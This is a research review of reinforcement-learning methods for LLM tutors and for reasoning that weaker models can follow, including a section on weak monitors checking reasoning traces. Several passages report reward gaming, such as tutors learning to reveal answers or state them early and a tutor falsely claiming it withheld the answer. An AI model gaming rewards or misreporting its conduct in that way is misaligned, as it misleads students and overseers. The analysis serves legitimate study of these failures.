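Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one conversation, from the tutor trained with λ = 0.75, as an example of good teaching. In the problem, someone who means to square a number presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number was therefore 81, and the right answer is 81², or 6561. The tutor led the student to 81 and announced that 81 was the answer. It then said it was not giving the answer away, and congratulated the student for repeating it.

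The tutor stated its final answer, which was wrong, though the conversation reads like guidance. Neither of the judge's prompts covers whether the tutor's statements are true. Only the success rate part of the reward would penalize such a mistake.

Measured leakage also depends heavily on the judge. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), a later study from the same group, used a broader definition of leakage that includes leaving the student only trivial work. Using this definition and a Gemini judge, the study measured leakage in 93 percent of conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B tutor and 83 percent with the PedagogicalRL tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured 29 percent for the same untrained model. The studies differ in other settings too, but a gap this large means that leakage rates from different papers are not comparable.

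The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor for groups of medical students. When its reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early.

### Sherpa: two gates in front of the student

Xu and colleagues object that PedagogicalRL's judges build a fixed idea of good teaching into the reward, even though students differ in what helps them. Their system, Sherpa, rewards a tutor only for the student's improvement and builds the differences between students into the simulated students. The tutor is Qwen3-8B and the student is a frozen Qwen3-1.7B. The problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems, excluding those the tutor could not solve and those the student could already solve reliably.

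The tutor first solves the problem privately and keeps its solution as notes. In training, it gets up to three attempts, and the trainer skips the problem if all three fail. The tutor then has at most ten turns with the student. The student attempts the problem eight times with the conversation in view and eight times without it. The reward is the success rate with the conversation minus the success rate without it.

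Every message must pass two gates, both run by a language model, before the student sees it. The guidance gate blocks a message that contains the final answer. Under its prompt, the model must find every number and arithmetic expression in the message, compute the values and compare them with the answer. If the answer is 168, the gate should block "42 + 126" as well as "168". It allows every earlier step, even a full solution missing only its last line.

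This rule is precise but crude. If the answer is 2, the rule as worded forbids the tutor from writing the number 2 anywhere. An algebraic answer such as x + 2 might still be allowed, because the prompt covers only numbers and arithmetic.

The adaptive gate blocks messages that do not suit the student's hidden preference. Xu and colleagues took six preferences from research on education:

- Attempt diagnosis: the tutor identifies what is right, wrong or missing in the student's last attempt and explains why.
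- Causal justification: the tutor explains why a step is valid.
- Subgoal decomposition: the tutor states the current subgoal and how it serves the overall goal.
- Step demonstration: the tutor carries out exactly one new step and then stops.
- Independent verification: the tutor checks an earlier result by a different method.
- Contrastive comparison: the tutor compares two plausible options for the same step and explains the decisive difference.

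When either gate blocks a message, the tutor receives a scripted complaint, such as a request to explain why the current step holds. The student model sees neither the message nor the complaint. The tutor has to infer the student's preference from these complaints and adapt to it. Xu and colleagues trained the main tutor on students with no preference and on students who wanted attempt diagnosis, subgoals or contrasts. They reserved the other three preferences for testing.

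Sherpa uses gates because instructing the student model to have a preference did not work. The instructed student improved about as much from unsuitable teaching as from suitable teaching. When it should only have complained, it did so in 29 percent of its replies and usually kept solving the problem. Choosing students from different model families did not help either, since all three families tested responded to the same teaching strategies. The preferences in Sherpa are therefore rules about which messages get through, not descriptions of how the student model learns.

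### Why a blocked message earns zero

The student never sees a blocked message, so it cannot affect the student's success. Xu and colleagues therefore set its return to zero regardless of the conversation's outcome, while each accepted message receives the conversation's full gain. They call this masking, and intend it to avoid any assumption about the blocked message's quality. A penalty would instead subtract a fixed amount for failing a gate.

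In practice, masking still changes the probability of a blocked message, and the size and direction of the change depend on how much the accepted messages helped the student. The trainer compares each message with those at the same turn of other conversations about the same problem, and subtracts the average return of the others. Suppose the second message passes in three conversations, whose gains are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and fails in a fourth. The blocked message gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, even if its conversation later produces the largest gain. Training then makes it less probable, much as a penalty would. If the other three conversations had instead confused the student and had negative gains, the blocked message would get a positive value, and training would make it more probable.

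Masking also makes the student's unaided score matter in training. With a frozen student and no masking, rewarding the gain produces the same updates as rewarding the final success rate, but with masking the updates differ. If a student succeeds 36 percent of the time both unaided and after an accepted but useless message, a reward for gain gives that message 0, the same as a blocked one. A reward for the final success rate would give it 0.36 and a blocked message 0, so the tutor would learn to pass the gates whether or not its messages taught anything.

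Masking made training more efficient, with little difference in student scores. After 500 updates, students scored 59.5 percent with a tutor trained with masking and 58.6 percent with one trained without it. Conversations averaged 5.0 turns with masking and 8.1 without, which reduced the text generated in training by about 38 percent.

### How much the students improved

Without tutoring, the students' accuracy on 528 test problems was 36 percent. The table gives their accuracy after tutoring, along with two results from MathTutorBench, a benchmark of tutoring skills. The teaching score is the share of the tutor's replies that a reward model scores higher than a human teacher's reply. Mistake location measures how well the tutor finds the first wrong step in a student's solution. All the tutors except Gemini started from Qwen3-8B.

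| Tutor | Students with no preference (percent) | All seven types of student (percent) | Teaching score (percent) | Mistake location (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2 | 48.6 | 52.5 | 37.1 |
| PedagogicalRL | 63.0 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Sherpa, students with no preference | 63.1 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 32.8 |
| Sherpa, students who want subgoals | 78.7 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 17.6 |
| Sherpa, four types of student | 76.2 | 69.0 | 79.2 | 30.3 |
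| Gemini 3.8 Flash, untrained | 78.1 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 80.3 |

The main Sherpa tutor beat PedagogicalRL by 16 points across the seven types of student, but a Sherpa tutor trained only on students with no preference did no better than PedagogicalRL. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the adaptive gates, not from rewarding student improvement in place of a judge's opinion.

The main tutor also did 13 points better with students who had no preference, so better compliance with the gates explains only part of its advantage. Student diversity may matter less than it seems from this comparison, because a tutor trained only on students who wanted subgoals reached 68.2 percent, within the range of the main tutor's three training runs. The main tutor did clearly better than that tutor on the teaching score and with students who wanted a single step demonstrated. Xu and colleagues suggest that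 explaining subgoals especially helps this student model.

An average of 1.4 messages per conversation reached the student from the trained tutor, compared with 2.6 from the untrained tutor. One accepted message from the trained tutor raised accuracy by 24.7 points, compared with 4.1 points for one from the untrained tutor. The trained tutor may teach much more clearly, or it may have learned to fit most of a solution into one message, which the guidance gate allows. Student accuracy is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the student takes its test on the same problem with the message still in view.

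Sherpa's gains carried over to other student models. Llama-3.1-8B students scored 53.5 percent with the trained tutor and 37.5 percent with the untrained one, while Gemma-3-1B students scored 21.7 and 14.3 percent. PedagogicalRL's tutor barely improved either model's score. The Sherpa tutor had therefore learned more than how to teach one small Qwen model, although the same gates applied to the held-out students.

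### Penalties and the weaker diagnosis of mistakes

To test whether explicit rules would help, Xu and colleagues trained two more tutors with a penalty for each failure at a gate. The teaching score fell from 79.2 to 70.6 percent with a penalty of 0.25, and to 66.0 percent with a penalty of 0.5. They conclude that penalties based on predefined criteria harm generalisation.

Student accuracy supports a weaker conclusion, because only the large penalty clearly lowered it. Accuracy was 69.0 percent without a penalty, 69.1 percent with the small one and 57.5 percent with the large one. The case against the small penalty rests on the benchmark's teaching score, whose reliability is uncertain. In *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues, and the reward model behind the teaching score matched their judgments on only 50.7 percent of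 the pairs, which is about chance. However, this test used whole dialogues, while the benchmark uses the model to score single replies.

Training also lowered the tutor's score for locating mistakes, from 37.1 to 30.3 percent. PedagogicalRL's score fell to 18.7, and even a tutor trained only on students who demanded a diagnosis of their attempts fell to 27.5. This is probably because a student can succeed after a fresh explanation of the method even if the tutor hasn't found the error. The adaptive gate checks that the tutor comments on a specific part of the attempt, but its prompt tells the judge to ignore mathematical correctness. The tutor's score for Socratic questioning, which measures how closely its questions match reference questions, also fell, from 25.3 to 21.9. Its scores for solving problems, recognising correct solutions and correcting mistakes rose slightly, the last from 74.8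 to 77.0 percent.

### What teachers preferred

Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high-school teachers to compare the trained tutor with the untrained one. They took 80 tutoring conversations from a Khan Academy dataset and made four versions of each, for a total of 320 cases. They used Gemini to add one sentence to the student's last message to request a particular kind of help. Both tutors wrote a short reply to each case, and three teachers judged each pair of replies without knowing which tutor wrote which.

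The teachers preferred the trained tutor in 728 judgments and the untrained one in 187, with 45 ties. Excluding ties, the trained tutor won 79.6 percent of the time. In one case, a student working on a tangent function asked to see a couple of approaches. The untrained tutor went straight to a solution, while the trained one outlined two approaches and suggested starting with one of them. Teachers most often said they chose a reply because it fitted the student's request. A minority preferred the untrained tutor because they thought the trained tutor's explanations could be overwhelming.

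This is good evidence that the trained tutor follows a student's request better. It does not show that people learn more from the tutor, because no student read the replies or took a test afterwards. Sherpa's training was also meant to develop the tutor's ability to discover a student's preference and to teach over several replies. The study tested neither, because the student stated the preference openly and each tutor wrote only one reply. The teachers did not compare Sherpa with PedagogicalRL or with a leading commercial model.

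*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 10 measured what people had learned. Only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Several controlled experiments found that AI tutoring improved learning when the help was well structured. In another, a tutor made students more engaged, but they did not learn significantly more than students who only read the material.

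### PEARL: good teaching written into the reward

Chang and colleagues take the approach that Sherpa's designers criticise. They argue that rewarding only correct answers misses much of what tutors should do, and they reward the quality of the tutoring. A judge model reads the whole dialogue and scores it on eight criteria: accuracy, control of leakage, completeness, manageable amounts of information, guiding questions, encouragement to reflect, adaptation to the student, and emotional support. An incomplete dialogue scores zero on all eight. The student takes no test afterwards.

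To build the judge, Chang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 803,000 judgments by Gemini-3-Pro. The judge agreed with the teachers on 82 percent of the 300 pairs of dialogues, more than any other model they tried.

PEARL rescales each criterion's scores separately within a group of dialogues, as GRPO does with rewards, and then averages the eight results. Without the rescaling, the criteria whose scores vary most would dominate the average.

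Reinforcement learning on these criteria lengthened the average dialogue from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, probably because a longer dialogue gives the tutor more chances to ask guiding questions and prompt reflection. Chang and colleagues then lowered the scores of dialogues that took more turns than the shortest complete one in the group, which brought the average back down to 6.9 rounds. The judge's score for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6, and its score for accuracy rose from 88.4 to 94.0.

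A separate Gemini model rated PEARL at 84.2 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for its starting model, and the score for leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the judge that provided the reward had learned from another Gemini model. Teachers who compared whole dialogues without knowing which tutor was which also preferred PEARL to its starting model, at a rate of 66.5 percent with ties counted as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL, which had preference rates of 43 and 41 percent against them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a higher reward means that real students learn more.

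PEARL and Sherpa define leakage differently, and each permits messages the other forbids. A tutor that works through everything except the last line passes Sherpa's guidance gate, but PEARL's judge should count this as leakage because the tutor has taken over the student's reasoning. PEARL's tutor can give a direct explanation to a student who is still stuck after repeated attempts without losing reward, whereas Sherpa's gate blocks the answer however long the student has struggled.

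### Whether good teaching can emerge from student success

Xu and colleagues argue that no fixed list of criteria can cover what each student needs, so the reward should come from what the student achieves. But Sherpa still relies on a specification of good teaching, which is now in the gates instead of the reward. The guidance gate is based on the view that a tutor should never state the final answer. The adaptive gate requires one of six methods that researchers chose, and a language model judges this using written criteria. A message that would have taught the student well gets no reward if it uses the wrong method.

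Sherpa's results suggest that this specification accounted for much of the gain in student accuracy. Accuracy was 52.0 percent when the tutor trained with the guidance gate alone and 69.0 percent when it also trained with three of the preferences. The comparison with penalties therefore tests two ways of enforcing the same rules, not the effect of having rules.

Putting the rules on the student's side still has an advantage, because designers can add a new kind of student without deciding how much its needs should count against those of others, whereas PEARL has to weigh its eight criteria against one another. But this approach depends entirely on the simulated students, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that these still make different errors from real ones. A student model fitted to human behaviour may give a better signal. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim*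 (2026) trained one tutor with such a model and another with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Competitive players rated the first tutor's advice higher for accuracy, teaching quality and personalisation.

Macina and colleagues tested more directly whether student success is enough. Their system, Eduardo, tests the student on a new problem with the same structure as the tutored one. It hides all the tutor's messages during the test, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. Telling the student the answer should therefore not help. The conversation also receives a fixed penalty if the tutor says anything false or hands over the solution at any point.

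Macina and colleagues trained versions of a tutor with 4 billion weights, removing one part of the design at a time. Without the two checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent under the full design. The students' gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the student went from its unaided score to perfect. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it did not lower it either, so training did not discourage it. They conclude that a reward for learning gains cannot by itself separate teaching from telling. They ran each version only once and at one size, but the difference in how often the tutor gave away the solution is large.

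Some teaching methods did emerge without appearing in the reward. In the largest Eduardo tutor, with 27 billion weights, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. Its mix of moves came to resemble that of leading models given an expert rubric for good tutoring. The rules explain part of this shift, because a tutor that may not hand over solutions has to do something else, such as ask questions. The rise in requests for justification is better evidence of emergence, since hints or analogies would have satisfied the rules just as well. But the test also favours such requests, because only the student's written reasoning remains visible.

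The same training made the tutor entirely stop asking students to work independently, a useful method. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of withdrawing support in this way appear over several problems, while each of their training conversations covers only one.

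## Reasoning rewarded when another model can finish it

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve problems itself, rather than to write only for a student as a tutor does. The model gets a further reward if a weaker model can take over its reasoning partway through and reach the correct answer. Lee and colleagues argue that robust reasoning should be useful to a model that did not write it.

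### The transfer reward

The helper is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the weak model is a frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training uses GRPO on 3,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem. The trainer keeps only the first part of each solution, cutting it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its tokens. The weak model receives the problem and this prefix, and writes one continuation. The random cut keeps the helper from fitting its text to a fixed stopping point.

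reward = 0.1 × A + 1.0 × T + format reward

Here A is 1 if the helper's own answer is correct, T is 1 if the weak model's answer is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. The format reward is for a well-formed response.

These weights make the weak model's success count ten times as much as the helper's own. A correct solution that the weak model fails to finish earns 0.1, while a wrong solution that the weak model turns into a correct one earns 1.0. The weak model never sees the last tenth of the text, so an error there lowers the helper's reward by only 0.1. The reward is also noisy, because with one continuation, a prefix that leads to success half the time earns 0 or 1 by chance.

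The design does not remove the answer from the prefix. If the helper wrote its answer within the first 30 percent of the text and justified it afterwards, the weak model could copy the answer wherever the text was cut. Lee and colleagues found that the trained helper's advantage was especially large for very short prefixes, and they take this as a sign that its early reasoning is more informative. Giving the answer earlier would produce the same pattern, and the researchers do not report checking where the answer first appears.

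### Accuracy, agreement and speed

The baseline is the same model trained only for correct answers. Lee and colleagues measured agreement between samples by drawing 64 solutions per problem and testing whether the most common answer was right.

| Test | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: correctness only | Accuracy: with transfer | Majority of 64: untrained | Majority of 64: correctness only | Majority of 64: with transfer |
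|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |

The transfer reward gave the best accuracy and the best majority vote on all four tests, but some of the differences are small. Accuracy on MATH-500 after correctness-only training is 76.2 percent in one of the paper's comparisons and 76.8 in another, so a lead of 0.8 points means little. The 5.8-point lead on AMC 2023 amounts to two or three of its 40 problems. The majority-vote gain on MATH-500 is 3.6 points for 16 samples and 2.0 for 64, though the abstract gives 3.6 as the gain for 64.

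Majority-vote accuracy can improve without the samples agreeing more. If all 64 samples for each problem gave the same answer, the majority score would equal the average accuracy, so a gap between the two indicates disagreement. On AMC 2023, the gap was 8.9 points after correctness-only training and 14.0 with the transfer reward, so the samples probably varied more with the transfer reward, even though the majority answer was correct more often. A result on MATH-500 is consistent with this. At least one of 64 samples was correct for 95.2 percent of problems before training, 92.2 percent after correctness-only training and 95.0 percent with the transfer reward.

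The gain in speed is larger. With the transfer reward, the helper reached 76.2 percent on MATH-500 after 40 updates, while correctness-only training needed 100 updates. The weak model's continuations add about 7 percent to the computation in each update, so total computation fell by 57 percent. Part of the speedup may come from a fuller training signal instead of clearer reasoning. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, correctness-only training gives the helper nothing to learn from. The weak model will often finish some of the eight and fail on others, so the transfer reward still varies between them.

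The benefit also depended on which models were used. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model as the reader, the Qwen helper scored 74.0 percent on MATH-500, below correctness-only training. With a Qwen reader half that size, it scored 77.6 percent. When Lee and colleagues trained a Llama helper with a Llama reader, accuracy was 45.0 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for correctness-only training, though majority-vote accuracy was again higher (63.4 versus 59.8 percent). In both cases where accuracy was below correctness-only training, the reader was the same Llama model. It differs from the Qwen readers in family and perhaps in mathematical ability, and the experiments don't show which difference matters.

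Lee and colleagues also tracked how often the weak model could finish the helper's reasoning. Under correctness-only training, this rate fell late in the run while accuracy held steady. Under the transfer reward, the rate kept rising. In their test of different prefix lengths, the weak model was the same Qwen model that supplied the reward, so the rise there shows that training worked as intended, but not that a held-out model would benefit.

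### Measuring transfer without training for it

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito apply a similar test to 12 open models that had not been trained to pass it. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) on MATH, GPQA and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each correct trace after every third sentence. Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion weights and Llama-3.2-1B with about 1 billion, then had up to 1,024 tokens to finish the problem from each cut.

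This gives a curve of the weak models' success against the share of the trace they have read, divided into 50 positions. Roytburg and colleagues summarise the curve with two measures, which they call first-order and second-order transfer utility:

average success = mean of the weak models' success rate over all positions

evenness = −(sum over positions of h × log h) / log 50

where h is the share of traces in which the weak model first succeeds at that position.

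If average success were the only reward, a model could score close to 100 percent by opening every trace with the correct answer, which the weak models could copy. Evenness would then be 0, because every first success would fall in the same position. It would be 0.59 (log 10 / log 50) if first successes were spread equally over ten of the 50 positions, and 1 if they were spread equally over all 50.

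Evenness is an imperfect safeguard because it pools first successes from many traces. A model that suddenly gave the answer at a random point in each trace would score close to 1, although no single trace led the reader there gradually. Evenness is also strongly related to trace length, with a rank correlation of −0.91 on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Average success has a correlation of +0.68 with length, so longer traces tend to score well on average success and badly on evenness.

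### Do more accurate models transfer less?

The table shows six of the 12 models. The first two columns of numbers cover all three tests and the others cover MATH.

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Rank in average success | Tokens per trace | Average success (percent) | Average success before the answer appears (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 581 | 34.7 | 29.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 2,164 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
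| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 3,456 | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 684 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 4,471 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 610 | 40.1 | 37.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate and came 11th in average success. Across all models and tests, accuracy and average success correlate at −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. The tendency is mild, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are clear exceptions that did well on both.

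The rankings are robust. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B ranked the 12 models very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights also gave similar rankings. To test whether copied answers explained the results, Roytburg and colleagues discarded every prefix in which a detector found the correct answer. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking was affected most, falling from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, which means much of its lead came from stating answers early. The MATH detector caught about three-quarters of such statements in a hand-labelled sample, so some copying probably remains.

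The link with accuracy is less certain than the rankings. Roytburg and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they resampled traces from the same 12 models, so it is weak evidence about other models. They also say in one place that they compare models only on problems that every model solved, and in another that they use every problem that a given model solved. Under the second rule, a less accurate model's traces would come from easier problems, which the weak models could also finish more easily, and that alone could produce a mild negative correlation.

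The length limit may have had a similar effect. Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens, and QwQ-32B solved only 40 percent of the MATH problems. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, allowed the same model 32,000 tokens and measured an average accuracy of 80.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, including two sets of AIME problems. A tight limit lowers the accuracy of models that reason at length, which are the models whose traces transfer best.

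Training experiments can better show whether rewarding correctness reduces transfer. Lee and colleagues' late decline is some evidence that it does. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) provides more. It trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, rewarding correct answers in some runs and imitating the dataset's worked solutions in others. Three other small models then read part of each trace without seeing the question and guessed the trained model's answer. They guessed less accurately from the Llama and Gemma traces after reward training than after imitation, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

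Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to how much each model had to learn. The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. The other two models had to develop new behaviour, and nothing in the reward kept their wording readable. However, imitating worked solutions tends to produce readable text, and the experiment did not compare the trained models' traces with those of the untrained ones.

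They also prove that any limit on a model's drift from human language lowers the highest reward it can reach. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model that answers hard questions better than people do has drifted even if its reasoning is clear. The proof therefore does not show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. With Qwen models, Lee and colleagues raised accuracy and transfer together.

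Existing reward models would not encourage transfer either. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three such models, including one that grades each step. For individual traces, the correlation between score and average success was between −0.09 and 0.02.

### Whether weak monitors catch more errors

If transfer matters for oversight, weak models should be better at finding errors in traces that are easy to continue. Roytburg and colleagues gave three weak models a problem and a complete trace and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most of the 12 models got wrong. In the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted one plausible error into a correct trace and carried it through to the final answer.

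The next table shows how a writer's average success on MATH correlates with the share of wrong traces the monitor caught and the share of its alarms that were justified.

| Monitor | Inserted errors: caught | Inserted errors: alarms justified | Natural errors: caught | Natural errors: alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.62 | +0.90 | +0.71 | +0.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +0.84 | +0.68 | +0.14 | +0.72 |
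| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.75 | +0.73 | +0.31 | +0.53 |

All three monitors raised fewer false alarms on traces that were easier to continue. The evidence that they also caught more errors on these traces is weaker. Phi-3-Mini did, OLMo did only with inserted errors, and Llama caught fewer of the inserted errors. Llama's result deserves little weight because its balanced accuracy on traces with inserted errors was 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Still, an overseer cares most about missed errors, and whether easier-to-continue traces reduce them depends on the monitor.

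Transfer is only a rough guide to how well a monitor will catch a particular writer's errors. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors but 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. It caught 83 percent of the errors of a smaller model distilled from R1, though that model ranked only seventh of the 12 in average success.

On the LSAT questions, Phi-3-Mini again raised fewer false alarms about traces that were easy to continue, but it was no better at catching inserted errors in them. On GPQA, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, and all three monitors performed close to chance. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking graduate-level science takes factual knowledge that a weak model lacks. Such a model can use a stated fact to finish a solution without being able to tell whether the fact is true.

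### Finishing a solution without following it

A weak model can reach the correct answer from a prefix without understanding it, either by copying an answer or by ignoring the text and solving the problem alone. Sullivan and Koller hid the question so that the weak model couldn't solve the problem alone. They also scored agreement with the prefix writer's answer instead of correctness, so the weak model got no credit for silently fixing a mistake.

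A model's failure to finish another model's reasoning is also ambiguous, because the reasoning may have been clear and the remaining steps too hard. Li and Goyal gave reasoning models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on mathematics problems that they could solve in at most one of eight attempts. On the problems shared by all the models tested, none succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time, even with reasoning from the model that had supplied its training data. Models also differ in how they respond to text they did not write. When Li and Goyal inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, Qwen3-1.7B solved 98.4 percent of the problems it could otherwise always solve, while AM-Thinking-32B, which is much better at mathematics, solved only 33.4 percent. A transfer reward computed with a single reader model would partly reflect how that model responds to such text.

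A continuation test does not directly reward the reader for rejecting bad steps, which checking requires. Roytburg and colleagues also let the weak models continue from traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Average success fell by 33 points, which suggests that wrong reasoning often misled the weak models, although the problems that strong models get wrong are also harder. Lee and colleagues offer one pair of solutions as an example of the transfer reward improving intermediate steps. The flaw in the correctness-only solution appears to be a line that still contains (j + k)³ after the model has replaced j + k with n, but the solution then continues correctly. A weak model could easily finish from there, so the transfer reward would do little to discourage this error.

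### Judged and actual importance of steps

Following reasoning can also mean knowing which steps led the model to its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this with a continuation test in which the model wrote 50 new endings from each point in its own trace.

importance of a step = chance of the original final answer after the step − chance before it

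In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the chance of a correct answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The chance then rose from about 52 to 94 percent, because that step uncovered a wrong sign. The two sentences look alike, and their wording does not show which one mattered.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could identify the important steps by reading. They counted a step as important if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.8 percent of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its extended thinking mode met this threshold. Judge models with up to 32 billion parameters did better than guessing but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

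Training the judges on measured values helped mostly with failed solutions. For most of the trained judges, 55 to 60 percent of the steps they rated in the top half percent were important when the final answer was wrong, close to the attainable limit of about 61 percent. When the final answer was right, only 8 to 16 percent were important, against a limit of 72 percent. The difference may arise partly because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

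This result limits what a reader can learn about the writer, but the reader can still check the solution. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero importance, because the model would have produced it anyway. A reader needs such a step to check a proof, but would look to the step about point A to learn why the model changed course. Even at its best, the transfer reward favours steps that the weak model needs. Du and colleagues warn that a prefix's value for one model may not carry over to another, so a weak model's success rate may not identify the steps that mattered to the helper.

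People have similar trouble seeing how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 adults the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy word problems and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that influenced it was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not the one that contained the distance.

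Levy and colleagues chose problems that educated adults can solve, so the participants could presumably have checked the arithmetic easily. Kirchner and colleagues' test, in which people judge whether a whole solution is valid, is closer to what oversight requires. Lee and colleagues did not run such a test on reasoning trained with the transfer reward.

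## Practice problems rewarded by a student's progress after training

The systems described so far base the reward on what a weak model does while reading the helper's text. Cetin and colleagues later trained students on the explanations, but they too computed the reward with a frozen reader. Training the student on the helper's text and rewarding the helper for how much the student improves is more direct. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan et al., 2026) does this with SOAR, a system in which the helper writes practice problems.

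### Two copies of one model

The helper and the student both start as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights. The student is therefore weak only relative to the target problems, which the helper cannot solve either.

The target problems come from three competition mathematics datasets, MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench. Sundaram and colleagues let the model try each problem 128 times and kept the ones it never solved. Of 5,000 MATH problems, 719 remained, and they split these evenly between training and testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on such problems.

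The model may still be able to solve a problem that passes the filter. A problem that it solves in 0.25 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of passing, and an 8 percent chance of being solved at least once in 32 new attempts. The untrained model solved 7.5 percent of the MATH test problems at least once in 32 attempts.

Sundaram and colleagues reasoned that a model that fails at a hard calculus problem may still be able to write easy exercises on the chain rule. The helper never sees the target problems and gets the same general prompt at every step. It writes each problem with an answer, which no program checks.

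### One update of the helper

SOAR has two nested loops of reinforcement learning. The inner loop trains students, and the outer loop trains the helper on the results. One pass through the outer loop has four steps.

1. The helper writes 256 problems with answers, and the trainer divides them into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the current student train separately for ten updates, with eight problems per update. A copy earns the most when its answer matches the one the helper stated.
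3. Every copy attempts the same 64 target problems, which the trainer draws anew for each pass. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the student before training.
4. The optimiser updates the helper, giving all 64 problems in a set the same reward.

One update of the helper therefore takes sixteen student trainings. The published settings also list a batch size of 2 for the helper, which may double this count. The optimiser compares each set's reward with the average of the other three. All four sets share the same starting student and target problems, so the amount subtracted in step 3 cancels out, as it does with a frozen reader.

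The subtraction does affect when the trainer keeps a trained student. Normally it discards all sixteen trained students and starts the next pass from the same baseline student. When the average reward over the last three passes exceeds 0.01, it promotes one of them to be the new baseline, choosing the student with the median result for the set with the highest reward. A gain of 0.01 on 64 problems is less than one extra problem solved. In one run on HARP, the reward rose until a promotion around step 27, fell because the new baseline was harder to improve, and rose again until another promotion around step 86. No run had more than four promotions in its 200 steps.

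Keeping the inner loop short saves the most computation. The outer loop needs only the final reward, so Sundaram and colleagues also avoid differentiating through the student's training, which would require tracing each problem's effect through every update.

### Progress compared with difficulty

Many earlier systems reward a problem for being suitably difficult, without measuring whether a student learns from it. For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other helpers with this kind of "learnability" reward. The reward is 0 if the student fails all 32 attempts at a problem, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

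They then trained new students on problems from each source together with the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that these students solved at least once in 32 attempts. The two OlympiadBench figures are for helpers trained on MATH and on HARP targets.

| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
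| With 128 problems from learnability helpers | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| With 128 problems from SOAR helpers | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
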